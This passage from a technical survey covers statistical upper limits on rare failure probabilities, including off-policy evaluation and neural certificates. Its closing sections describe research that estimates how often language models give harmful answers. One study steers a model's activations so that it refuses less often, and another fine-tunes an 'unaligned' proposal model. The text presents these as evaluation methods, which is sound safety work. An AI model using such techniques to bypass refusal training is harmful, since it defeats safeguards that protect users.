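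But this depends on the assumption that all states share one probability. Without it, the analyst must estimate each transition separately, including transitions that never appear in the data. For a transition that never appears in n visits to its state, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson formula gives the 95% upper limit

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A transition that never occurs in 10,000 visits to a state can still have a probability of 0.0003. If most runs visit that state and the transition leads straight to failure, the failure probability could be far higher than a typical target probability. To rule out a direct transition to failure with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹, the analyst needs about 1.5 billion visits, roughly as many observations as it would take to see the failure directly.

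Importance sampling cannot make up for this lack of data. The search over the ranges cannot account for a transition that no simulated run uses, so the proposal must give positive probability to every transition that any chain within those ranges allows.

The analyst also needs all the ranges to be right at once. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) describe the usual solution in *What Are the Odds?*, which is to divide the permitted error probability δ equally among the k transitions. Each range gets an error probability of δ/k, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. The upper limit for an unseen transition rises from ln(1/δ)/n to about ln(k/δ)/n. For 10,000 transitions at the 95% level, it is 12.2/n instead of 3/n, so each state needs about four times as many visits. The larger burden is that every state needs its own visits, including states that the real system rarely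 enters.

Existing tools usually compute these ranges with Hoeffding's inequality. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval or the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. They find that in the worst case, a transition with probability 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.2 to 1.44 times as many samples as these intervals. The difference is much larger for rare transitions. Estimating a probability of 0.0003 to within 0.00025, as in the four-state example, with an error probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 98 million visits with Hoeffding's inequality and about 150,000 with Clopper-Pearson.

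Knowing which transitions are possible saves more samples. A state with one successor needs no estimate, and a state with two needs only one. The analyst can also skip states from which reaching the target is certain or impossible, whatever the exact probabilities. In nine tests, Meggendorfer and colleagues matched the standard method's precision with 2 to 134 times fewer samples. In the best case, they needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. But the resulting interval for the target probability was about 0.04 wide, which is too wide to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹.

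An analyst who does not know which transitions are possible can instead use a lower bound p_min on every positive transition probability. Once the lower limits for the probabilities of a state's observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains, so the state can have no other successors. (The paper prints p_min instead of 1 − p_min.) This requires at least about 3/p_min visits per state, and the analyst must justify p_min by other means.

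Some systems also contain choices, such as which action a controller takes. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, extend exact verification to interval models with such choices and derive probabilistic guarantees for ranges learned from data. They find that the structure of the ranges strongly affects how the standard techniques carry over.

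### Limiting the distance between models

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) describes uncertainty by allowing any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of a nominal normal distribution, rather than by giving ranges for single transitions. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

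The worst distribution moves the mass closest to the target into it until the allowance runs out. The highest possible target probability is therefore the nominal probability of lying within some distance u of the target, where u satisfies

E(d²; d ≤ u) = ρ².

Here d is the distance from a random point to the target, and the mean counts only points with d at most u. Ahn and colleagues estimate both u and the worst-case probability from the same importance sampling runs. In a two-dimensional example with a worst-case probability of 3.08 × 10⁻⁶, their method reduced the variance by a factor of about 220,000 compared with plain simulation. The theory covers convex targets and normal nominal distributions, and the interval relies on the central limit theorem. But for a fixed u, their formula gives a finite bound on the weights, so a guaranteed interval looks feasible.

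Ahn and colleagues also prove that the worst-case probability shrinks no faster than about ρ²/L² as the distance L from the centre of the distribution to the target grows, while the nominal probability shrinks roughly like e^(−L²/2). For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 10 with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, but with ρ = 0.001 the worst-case probability is at least 10⁻⁸. A Wasserstein limit allows a tiny share of the probability mass to jump from the centre to the target, like a transition that the model omits. Limits on the ratio between true and modelled probabilities exclude such jumps, but the analyst must know every possible transition to justify these limits.

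## What can be guaranteed when only the agent's policy is changed?

An analyst does not need the transition probabilities if the recorded runs and the runs of interest differ only in how an agent chooses its actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Off-policy evaluation uses runs collected under a behaviour policy β to estimate how an evaluation policy π would perform. For example, a company can evaluate a new rule for choosing advertisements before any customer sees its choices. In a safety problem, β might be the current controller and π a proposed replacement. The target probability p is then the probability that a run under π ends in failure.

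### The environment's probabilities cancel

In a run, the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent acts again. The probability of the whole run under π is

P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

Under β, the factors P(…) are the same and only the action probabilities differ. Dividing one product by the other leaves

ρ = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/β(a_H|s_H)]

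for a run with H actions. The weight is ρ if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Computing it takes only the recorded states and actions and the two policies. The runs can come from the real system, so the interval covers the real failure probability and no error in a model can spoil it.

The two policies must face the same environment, and the analyst must know β exactly. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) notes that the main anytime-valid intervals depend on this knowledge, so they cannot be used on data where nobody recorded how the actions were chosen. Like any proposal, β must also give positive probability to every action π might take, or the estimate will be too low. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that lower limits stay valid even when β does not meet this condition.

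The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other approaches that avoid the long product of ratios. They learn a model of the environment, learn the expected future reward from each state, or combine such learning with importance sampling. Using a learned model reintroduces the modeling errors that importance sampling avoids because the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio.

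### How the bound grows with the length of a run

If no single ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s) exceeds c, the ratio of a run with H actions is at most c^H. With c = 1.2 and H = 100, this is

1.2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8.3 × 10⁷.

If the analyst uses this number as the weight bound M, then N = 10⁶ runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3M/N ≈ 250 on the failure probability, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

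Such large ratios hardly ever occur. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 under β and 0.6 and 0.4 under π. The ratio for a single action is then 1.2 or 0.8. The ratio for a run of 100 actions reaches 1.2¹⁰⁰ only if the agent picks the first action every time, which has probability 8 × 10⁻³¹ under β. The largest ratio among a million runs is typically about 2,000. The mean square of a single-action ratio is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04, so the second moment of ρ is 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50. The second moment also grows exponentially with the length of the run, but far more slowly than the bound.

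### Lower limits from truncated weights

Thomas and colleagues use this gap between the possible and the typical ratio. They score each run by a return R between 0 and 1, such as the share of advertisements that a user clicked. The weighted return X = ρR is non-negative and its mean is the expected return under π. They replace X by

Y = min(X, c),

where c is now a threshold chosen by the analyst. Truncation can only lower the mean, so any valid lower limit for the mean of Y is also one for the mean of X. Since Y lies between 0 and c, Maurer and Pontil's inequality applies with c in place of the enormous bound on X. With V the sample variance of the Y values, the lower limit is

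Ȳ − √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The last term grows with the threshold, but setting the threshold too low cuts away too much of the mean. The proof also requires a threshold that does not depend on the data it is applied to, so Thomas and colleagues choose it from a twentieth of the runs and compute the limit from the rest. Runs may come from several behaviour policies, each with its own threshold.

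They tested the method on a simplified version of the mountain-car problem, in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. The runs had at most 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was above 10⁹, but the largest among 100,000 runs was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The 95% lower limits were:

| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Truncated returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
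| Maurer and Pontil, no truncation | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best threshold was about 100. Anderson's inequality also avoids using the bound on X, because it uses the same Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality as Budde and colleagues' lower limit.

A second test used a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. An agent chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. After two million runs under the existing policy, the lower limit for the new policy's average was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement at the 95% level. After five million runs it was 0.0803. Thomas and colleagues then ran the new policy in the simulator for another million runs, which raised the limit to 0.081 (printed as 0.81). The lower limit from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

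In 2025, a betting method removed the need for a threshold. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, test each candidate value m for the mean by multiplying a player's capital by

1 − b + b·X/m

after each run. The stake b lies between 0 and 1, so the capital cannot become negative however large X is. Instead of choosing one stake, the player divides the initial capital among all stakes and lets each share grow. The total comes within a factor of √(π(n + 1)) of what the best fixed stake would have earned, so the analyst has nothing to tune.

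Ryu and colleagues also prove how close the limit comes to the true mean μ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap is at most the larger of

√(48σ²F/n) and 12μF/n, where F = ln(√(π(n + 1))/δ²)

and σ² is the variance of X. Thomas and colleagues proved that their limit is valid but gave no such bound on the gap.

Ryu and colleagues compared their betting method with Maurer and Pontil's inequality and logarithmic smoothing. They used each method to try to pick the best of 48 policies, on three data sets and at three sample sizes. The betting method gave the highest average improvement in five of the nine cases, and in the other four its difference from the best was not statistically significant. These results measure the quality of the chosen policy, not how tight the limits are.

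### Upper limits on rare failures

Truncation does not give a valid upper limit on the failure probability p, because the truncated average may be far too low. The analyst can count successes instead. Let F now be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The weighted success ρ(1 − F) is non-negative and has mean 1 − p, so a lower limit L on that mean gives the upper limit 1 − L on p. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) likewise controls the tail of the weighted returns so that the limits of Thomas and colleagues can be used as both upper and lower limits.

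The result is valid for runs of any length and needs no bound on ρ. But it relies on estimating a number close to 1, and the error in that estimate may be much larger than p. In the example with two actions and 100 steps, ρ has a standard deviation of about 7. After a million runs, the average weighted success has a standard error of about 0.007, so the upper limit on failure will typically be above 1%, even if no run fails. Plain simulation of π would give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ from a million runs without a failure.

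An analyst who knows nothing about the environment cannot get the limit much below 1/N by using a better formula. An altered environment could match the true one except that, with probability ε, a run starts with a hidden fault that causes a failure whatever the agent does. By the earlier argument about an altered distribution, a valid 95% upper limit falls below ε in the true environment with probability at most 0.05/(1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1/N this bound is about 0.14, so the upper limit is 1/N or more in at least 86% of experiments.

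The argument holds for every β. Changing the agent's actions cannot make a fault more common if the fault does not depend on them. A proposal for a Markov chain can raise the fault's probability, but only because the analyst has a model that includes the fault.

A little knowledge of the environment can restore the benefit. Suppose the evaluation policy takes a risky action with probability 0.001 per run, and runs with that action fail with probability 0.01. If no other runs fail, p is 10⁻⁵. The analyst collects 10,000 runs under a behaviour policy that takes the risky action half the time. About 50 fail, each with weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

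If the analyst can prove that only the risky action leads to failure, M is 0.002. The scaled Clopper-Pearson limits, each at the 95% level, are then about 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Without that proof, a run that avoids the risky action might also fail, and its weight would be 0.999/0.5 ≈ 2. From the roughly 5,000 such runs, the analyst can conclude only that a run of this kind fails with probability below about 6 × 10⁻⁴, so the upper limit is about 50 times higher. The lower limit stays the same because it remains valid when every weight is truncated at 0.002.

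The same holds in general. The mean of ρ over all runs is 1, so its largest value is at least 1. A weight bound below 1 therefore requires proof that the runs with large ratios do not fail. Such a proof requires knowledge of the environment, which the cancellation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Limits based on the second moment

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) replaces the bound on the largest ratio by the second moment of ρ, which is the exponential of a quantity called the 2-Rényi divergence between the two policies' runs. If B is this second moment and returns lie between 0 and 1, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, gives the lower limit

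X̄ − √(B·(1 − δ)/(δ·N)).

The same allowance above the average gives a valid upper limit.

The analyst can bound B without knowing the environment. If the mean square of the next ratio is at most d in every state, each step multiplies the second moment by at most d, so B is at most d^H. For the two actions above, this gives the value of about 50. The method suits robots and other agents with continuous actions, whose policies are often normal distributions. The ratio between two normal densities can be unbounded, but its second moment is finite as long as the variance of π is less than twice that of β. (The paper prints this condition without squaring the standard deviations.) *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends these limits to data in which some runs are cut short.

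The width is a serious problem for rare failures. With B = 50 and a million runs, the allowance is 0.031 at the 95% level. If the policies are identical, B is 1 and the allowance is still 0.0044. The allowance shrinks as 1/√N instead of 1/N because B does not depend on how rarely runs fail.

### Self-normalised weights

The ordinary estimate divides the sum of the weighted returns by the number of runs. The self-normalised estimate divides it by the sum of the ratios:

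(ρ₁R₁ + … + ρ_N·R_N)/(ρ₁ + … + ρ_N).

The self-normalized estimate always lies between 0 and 1, however large any one ratio is, but it is biased. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower limit for it. The paper builds on *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019), which needed neither bounded ratios nor truncation. The Efron-Stein inequality bounds the variance of an estimate by how much the estimate changes when a fresh observation replaces an old one. Since both policies are known, a computer can simulate fresh actions and calculate this change.

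The method is for contextual bandits, problems in which each run consists of one observed situation, one action and one reward. Kuzborskij and colleagues leave problems with many steps to future work. Their proof also assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns the reward. They added this assumption to repair an error in how the original version of the proof treated the bias. The assumption is natural for classification, where one label is right, but it does not hold for a safety problem with several safe actions in the same situation.

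In a test with 10,000 observations, the policies differed so much that the data held only about as much information as 655 observations under π. The lower limit was below the true value in all 100 repetitions. A method based on empirical likelihood, which is justified only for large samples, gave limits closer to the true value, but their coverage fell short of the stated level at high confidence levels. Another test used 5,000 observations to choose between three policies. Selecting the policy with the highest Efron-Stein limit gave an average reward of 1.000, compared with 0.710 for a method that shrinks large ratios. A Chebyshev limit for the self-normalised estimate was too loose to choose any policy.

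The limit is less useful for rare failures, however, because it includes an allowance of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) for the random choice of situations. After a million runs, this is still 0.0014 at the 95% level, before any allowance for the ratios.

### Intervals that allow early stopping

A company that is testing a new policy wants to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, adapt the betting intervals for bounded quantities to this problem. For a candidate value v of the expected return, each observation multiplies the player's capital by

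1 + λ₁(ρ − 1) + λ₂(ρR − v).

The bet on ρ − 1 is fair because the mean of ρ is 1. The stakes must keep the capital non-negative for every ratio up to a known maximum. To obtain the upper limit, they replace R by 1 − R and v by 1 − v, the same exchange of failure for success as before. They present the method for contextual bandits, but the proof uses only the two means, so it also covers whole runs if the known maximum is c^H.

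In one experiment, Karampatziakis and colleagues compared two policies for recognising handwritten digits, whose success rates differed by about 0.17. The old policy gave every digit a probability of at least 0.01, so no ratio could exceed 100. The method needed 657 observations, all collected under the old policy, to show at the 99% level that the new policy was better. That is about 50% more than the 440 observations needed for a direct comparison, half of which were collected under the new policy.

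*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives confidence intervals that don't require a known maximum ratio. In its example, most patients in a trial receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000, so most ratios are 5 and a few are 1,000. An interval based on the maximum would be much too wide, so the paper's interval depends on the observed variance instead. The behaviour policy may also change during the trial in response to earlier results. If the weighted rewards are independent and identically distributed with finite variance, the width can shrink in proportion to √(ln ln t/t) after t observations, even if the ratios have no upper bound.

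*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) still uses their intervals to search for the best policy, with separate quantities for the lower and upper limits. *SNPL* (2025) proves lower limits that hold at every sample size. Because these may be too conservative, it also gives approximate intervals that are justified only for large samples.

The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits on the probability of a rare failure after a million runs without one, calculated from the published formulas for several of these methods. All the limits assume that the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1. The limit for the self-normalised method also assumes that the method's condition on rewards holds.

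| Method | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| Plain simulation, Clopper-Pearson | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Karampatziakis and colleagues | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Thomas and colleagues, threshold 1 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ryu and colleagues, simpler variant | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Second-moment limit | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Kuzborskij and colleagues | 9.4 × 10⁻³ |

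## Can the required knowledge be had for a learned agent?

The guaranteed constructions require the analyst to draw runs from a proposal, compute their weights and prove a weight bound close to p. The coupling method also requires an order on the states. When the system contains a neural network, whether the analyst can meet these requirements depends mainly on where the randomness comes from.

The easiest case is a neural controller in a simulator with explicit random inputs. The simulator computes the next state as f(x, π(x), ω), where x is the current state, π(x) is the network's action and ω is a random input, such as a gust of wind, with a known distribution. A proposal only needs to draw ω from a different distribution. The weight of a failing run is then the product of the density ratios of its random inputs, and a network of any size adds no factor to that product.

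Without a model of the environment, the analyst can alter only the agent's own actions. The environment's probabilities then cancel in the likelihood ratio, but by the earlier argument about a hidden fault, a valid upper limit still cannot fall much below 1/N. Running the policy unchanged gives about as low a limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this, treating the policy as a black box and applying the Clopper-Pearson formula to independent episodes.

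A language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. The probability of a response is therefore a product with one factor per token, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. An agent that uses tools also receives their output, such as search results, between its messages. If the proposal changes only the token probabilities, the probabilities of the tools' outputs cancel in the likelihood ratio, like those of any environment. The analyst still needs the token probabilities under both models, which the provider of a commercial model may not disclose. Faults in the tools remain subject to the 1/N limit unless the analyst can also model the tools.

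| Requirement | Neural controller, simulated random inputs | Neural policy, unmodelled environment | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw runs from a proposal and compute weights | Yes, by changing the distribution of the inputs | For the agent's actions only | For tokens, if their probabilities are available |
| Prove a weight bound near p | In small systems with a verified certificate, or if the failure set is monotone | Not without some knowledge of the environment | Only by bounding the risk of every possible continuation |
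| Find an order on the states | Rarely, and the proof must include the network | Impossible to check | No natural order |

### Why a neural policy breaks the order

The coupling for two queues worked because extra customers never made an overflow less likely. A policy that reacts to the state can reverse this relation, because it may choose a safer action in a state that is worse in every coordinate.

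Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its controller chooses how hard to brake once a second. It brakes at 4 m/s² when the obstacle is at least 28 metres away and at 8 m/s² when it is closer. From 26 metres, the car brakes hard immediately and stops after 25 metres. From 30 metres, it brakes gently for the first second and covers 18 metres. It then has 12 metres left at a speed of 16 m/s, but needs 16 metres to stop, so it crashes. The car is therefore safer starting from 26 metres than from 30, even though the controller follows an ordinary rule of braking harder when the obstacle is closer.

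A coupling that ranks states by distance would fail here because training does not normally force a network's failure probability to rise with each coordinate of the state. The analyst would have to prove this order for the network and its environment together, and retraining the network could invalidate the proof.

One way around this is to prove the bound from the environment alone. Let v(x) be the failure probability from state x if the agent always takes the most dangerous action available. No action can raise v on average, so v is superharmonic under every policy. But the resulting weight bound is the failure probability of the worst possible agent. For the car it is 1, because a controller that never brakes always crashes. The bound can be useful if a separate mechanism restricts the actions, such as an emergency brake that overrides the network.

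### Neural supermartingale certificates

A superharmonic function need not come from an order or a reduced model. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a second neural network V to act as one. The controller should bring the system to a goal region without entering an unsafe region, so here p is the probability of failing to do so. To prove that p is at most κ, V must meet these conditions:

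- V is never negative, and it is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/κ everywhere in the unsafe region.
- In every state outside the goal region where V is at most 1/κ, one step lowers V on average by at least some fixed ε > 0.

A run can reach the unsafe region only if V rises by a factor of 1/κ, although V tends to fall. By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most κ. The constant decrease ε also rules out runs that continue forever without reaching either region.

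If the target event is entry into the unsafe region, these conditions give a weight bound. Let v be the smaller of κV and 1, and set it to 0 in the goal region. Then v is superharmonic and equals 1 in the unsafe region, so its value at the start, which is at most κ, bounds both p and the weights.

The third condition must hold at infinitely many states, and good results on a sample of them prove nothing about the rest. Žikelić and colleagues therefore alternate between training and verification:

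1. A training program adjusts V so that the conditions hold at a finite set of states. It can adjust the policy at the same time.
2. A verification program lays a grid over the state space, so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. From each relevant grid point, it computes an upper bound on the average of V after one step. To do so, it divides the possible random inputs into cells and bounds V over each cell by interval arithmetic, which sends whole ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values.
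3. The program checks that this bound is lower than V at the grid point by more than a margin τK.
4. If a grid point fails the check, the program adds it to the training set, refines the grid and repeats the process.

The margin covers the states between grid points. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of V, the simulator and the policy. A move of τ away from a grid point changes V by at most L_V·τ. It changes the action by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and V in the next state by at most L_V times that. The total is τK, where

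K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

If V decreases on average by more than τK at a grid point, it also decreases on average at every nearby state. The program checks the other two conditions by bounding V over each grid cell.

The method has worked on small problems. Žikelić and colleagues tested it on three: a two-dimensional system, an inverted pendulum and a task in which an agent steers past two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each attempt had a three-hour limit. The best certificates proved that p is at most 6.7%, 7.9% and 9.6% respectively.

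In these tests the program trained the policy and the certificate together. In a second experiment, it started from three policies that had received only brief training. It found no certificate for any of them when it had to leave them unchanged, but succeeded on two when it could also adjust the policy. Some of the unchanged policies may have been unsafe, but the result suggests that certifying an agent without changing it is harder than training one to be certifiable.

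A failure with a probability of a few per cent is not a rare event. If the true probability is much lower, 44 plain runs will probably all finish without a failure, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 6.6%. The certificate has the advantage of holding with certainty, for every initial state and for runs of any length.

Extending this check to rare events would take a lot of computation. At an initial state V is at most 1, so the margin τK must be below 1 there. V also has to rise from 1 to 1/κ over the distance D between the initial states and the unsafe region, so L_V is at least (1/κ − 1)/D, and K is at least L_V. The grid spacing τ can therefore be at most about κD. For κ = 10⁻⁸, that requires about 10⁸ grid points along each axis, or 10¹⁶ in two dimensions.

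This calculation assumes one Lipschitz constant for the whole state space. Using separate constants for different regions would help, and working with logarithms might too. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites a method by Badings and colleagues that verifies policies with logarithmic neural certificates. Other follow-up papers deal with policies built from several parts (*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, 2023), models with unknown parameters (*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, 2026) and checks made while the system runs (*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, 2026).

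### What sampling could add to a certificate

A certificate's bound κ may be far above p, and importance sampling could estimate the ratio p/κ. With κ = 0.067, the lowest possible 95% upper limit after N runs is about 3κ/N ≈ 0.2/N, which is 15 times lower than the 3/N for plain simulation. A certificate with a smaller κ would lower it further.

The hard part is drawing the runs. The simulator needs the average of v over all possible next states to find the leftover probability that goes to the rejecting state. When v comes from a neural network, no formula gives this average.

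The cells used in verification offer a way round the problem. Let dⱼ be the probability that the random input falls in cell j, and let uⱼ be an upper bound on v after such an input. From state x, the simulator chooses cell j with probability dⱼ·uⱼ/v(x) and then draws ω inside that cell from its nominal distribution. The step multiplies the weight by

v(x)/uⱼ ≤ v(x)/v(next state),

so the product along a failing run is still at most v(s₀). The cell probabilities must add up to no more than 1, which the simulator can check in each state it visits. If they add up to more, it divides the cells further. When the random inputs are bounded, small enough cells always work, because the certificate guarantees a decrease on average.

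This construction follows from the published conditions but has not been tested. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of random inputs per step, so the construction suits only systems with few such inputs.

### Learning an outer approximation of the failure set

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, use an order on the random inputs instead of the states. They collect all the random inputs of a run in one vector X with a known normal distribution. The target probability p is then the probability that X falls in an unknown failure set. They assume that this set is monotone, meaning that if an input vector x causes a failure, so does every vector at least as large in each coordinate. They also assume that every coordinate of a failing vector is positive.

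Under this assumption, one safe run proves that every input in the box between the origin and the simulated point is safe. The union of these boxes contains no failures, so the entire failure set lies outside it. The probability of the region outside the union is therefore at least p. This bound has no sampling error.

The union of boxes has a jagged boundary, which makes importance sampling inefficient. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe inputs from failing ones, then shift its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes, so the remaining region still contains every failure. In a two-dimensional example, this reduced the proposal's components from 64 to 2.

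Each component is a normal distribution centred on a dominating point, the most likely point in its part of the outer region. An optimisation program finds these points one at a time until they cover the whole region. If the proposal misses a dominating point, the resulting error can go unnoticed. In the same example, a cross-entropy proposal with a single component underestimated p by about 50%, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5%.

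The containment of the failure set is exact, but the theorem about sampling is asymptotic. For a given tolerance a and error probability δ, it shows that the number of runs needed to keep the estimate above (1 − a)p with probability 1 − δ grows only polynomially in the logarithm of one over the outer region's probability. It does not supply the constants, so it gives no valid interval for a particular number of runs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a later version, uses the same term, "relaxed efficiency certificate".

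The geometry does supply a weight bound, however. Let r be the distance from the mean of X to the nearest dominating point, in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. Each part of the outer region lies beyond a plane through its dominating point. Beyond that plane, the nominal density is at most e^(−r²/2) times the density of the component centred there. With J equally likely components, every weight is therefore at most

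M = J·e^(−r²/2).

With one dominating point at r = 6, M is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the outer region is everything beyond the plane, its probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a fifteenth of M. The scaled Clopper-Pearson interval gives a guaranteed upper limit on the outer region's probability, and hence on p. This step requires fresh runs, because the earlier ones determined the region.

The limit is valid under the monotonicity assumption but may be far above p. Suppose X has 15 independent coordinates and the analyst draws 10,000 safe points from the nominal distribution. A new point lies below a given old one in every coordinate with probability 2⁻¹⁵, so the boxes cover at most 10,000/32,768 ≈ 31% of the nominal probability, leaving at least 69% in the outer region. A useful limit needs safe points near the edge of the failure set, so Arief and colleagues take their first samples from a cross-entropy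 proposal.

Arief and colleagues tested the method on a car that follows another for 60 seconds while the car in front goes through 15 random accelerations. For one setting, the neural classifier produced 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone. They estimate that determining whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

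The rear car in this test uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for acceleration, rather than a learned controller. Neural networks appear only in the estimation method. Arief and colleagues say that even this system is only close to monotone and that the method has no guarantee without monotonicity. A neural controller is likely to violate monotonicity for the same reason that it breaks an order on the states. If the car in front brakes harder early, the rear car may slow down sooner and avoid a later crash.

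### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability that a small language model outputs a particular token when its input is drawn from a specified distribution. The models always choose the most likely next token, so only the input is random. They compared importance sampling over inputs with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate it. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling. They concluded that stronger guarantees would require new methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting and studies probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

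Other recent work fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random output is harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show why a single answer can mislead. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with safety training. When the model always chose the most likely token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

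To obtain such answers more often, they make the model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. This steered model serves as the proposal, sometimes only for the first part of the answer. They also mix its token probabilities with the original model's at every step. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The comparison covers only probabilities that plain sampling can measure, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples produced no harmful answer. Yet their results include an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4 on one request. Finding no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples gives a 95% upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability, so it could not reveal whether the estimate is too low by many orders of magnitude.

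Mixing the original model with the steered one at every token keeps the weight bound finite, but the bound grows with each token. If the original model has a 90% share in the mixture and the answer has 200 tokens, the bound is 0.9⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁹. Steering only the first ten tokens lowers it to 2.9, but a bound that ignores which responses are harmful cannot be below 1.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the proposal by changing the model's parameters, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. Many of these events were the appearance of a particular token. For token events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With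 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over events.

These tests are stronger evidence of accuracy than a comparison with a few plain hits, but they don't establish an upper limit for a new event. Yang and colleagues use the spread of the observed importance weights to adjust training, and warn that these weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

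The zero-variance proposal can't be computed in practice here either. It requires the probability of failure after every partial response, which is a sum over all possible continuations. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences.

A superharmonic function would only have to bound these probabilities from above. Take the event that a certain token appears among the next L tokens. If the token's probability at each step is at most c after every text that does not yet contain it, then c times the number of remaining tokens is superharmonic, and M = L·c. But the token "Francisco" may be very rare in answers to a given prompt and still be almost certain after "San", so c would have to be close to 1. A useful function would therefore have to depend on the text, and the analyst would have to prove the inequality for every text the model could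 produce. For a harmful action with no simple description in tokens, even writing down a candidate function is difficult.

### Splitting partial responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event without likelihood ratios. The method starts generating N responses, each with weight 1/N. At set points it pauses and groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the event, judged, for example, from the model's internal values. It then randomly copies some responses and drops others so that small, promising groups get more continuations, and divides each group's total weight equally among its new members. The estimate is the total weight of the final responses in which the event occurs.

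Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for every N and every way of grouping the responses. They also prove that its error is approximately normal when N is large, but this result does not give an interval with guaranteed coverage at a fixed N.

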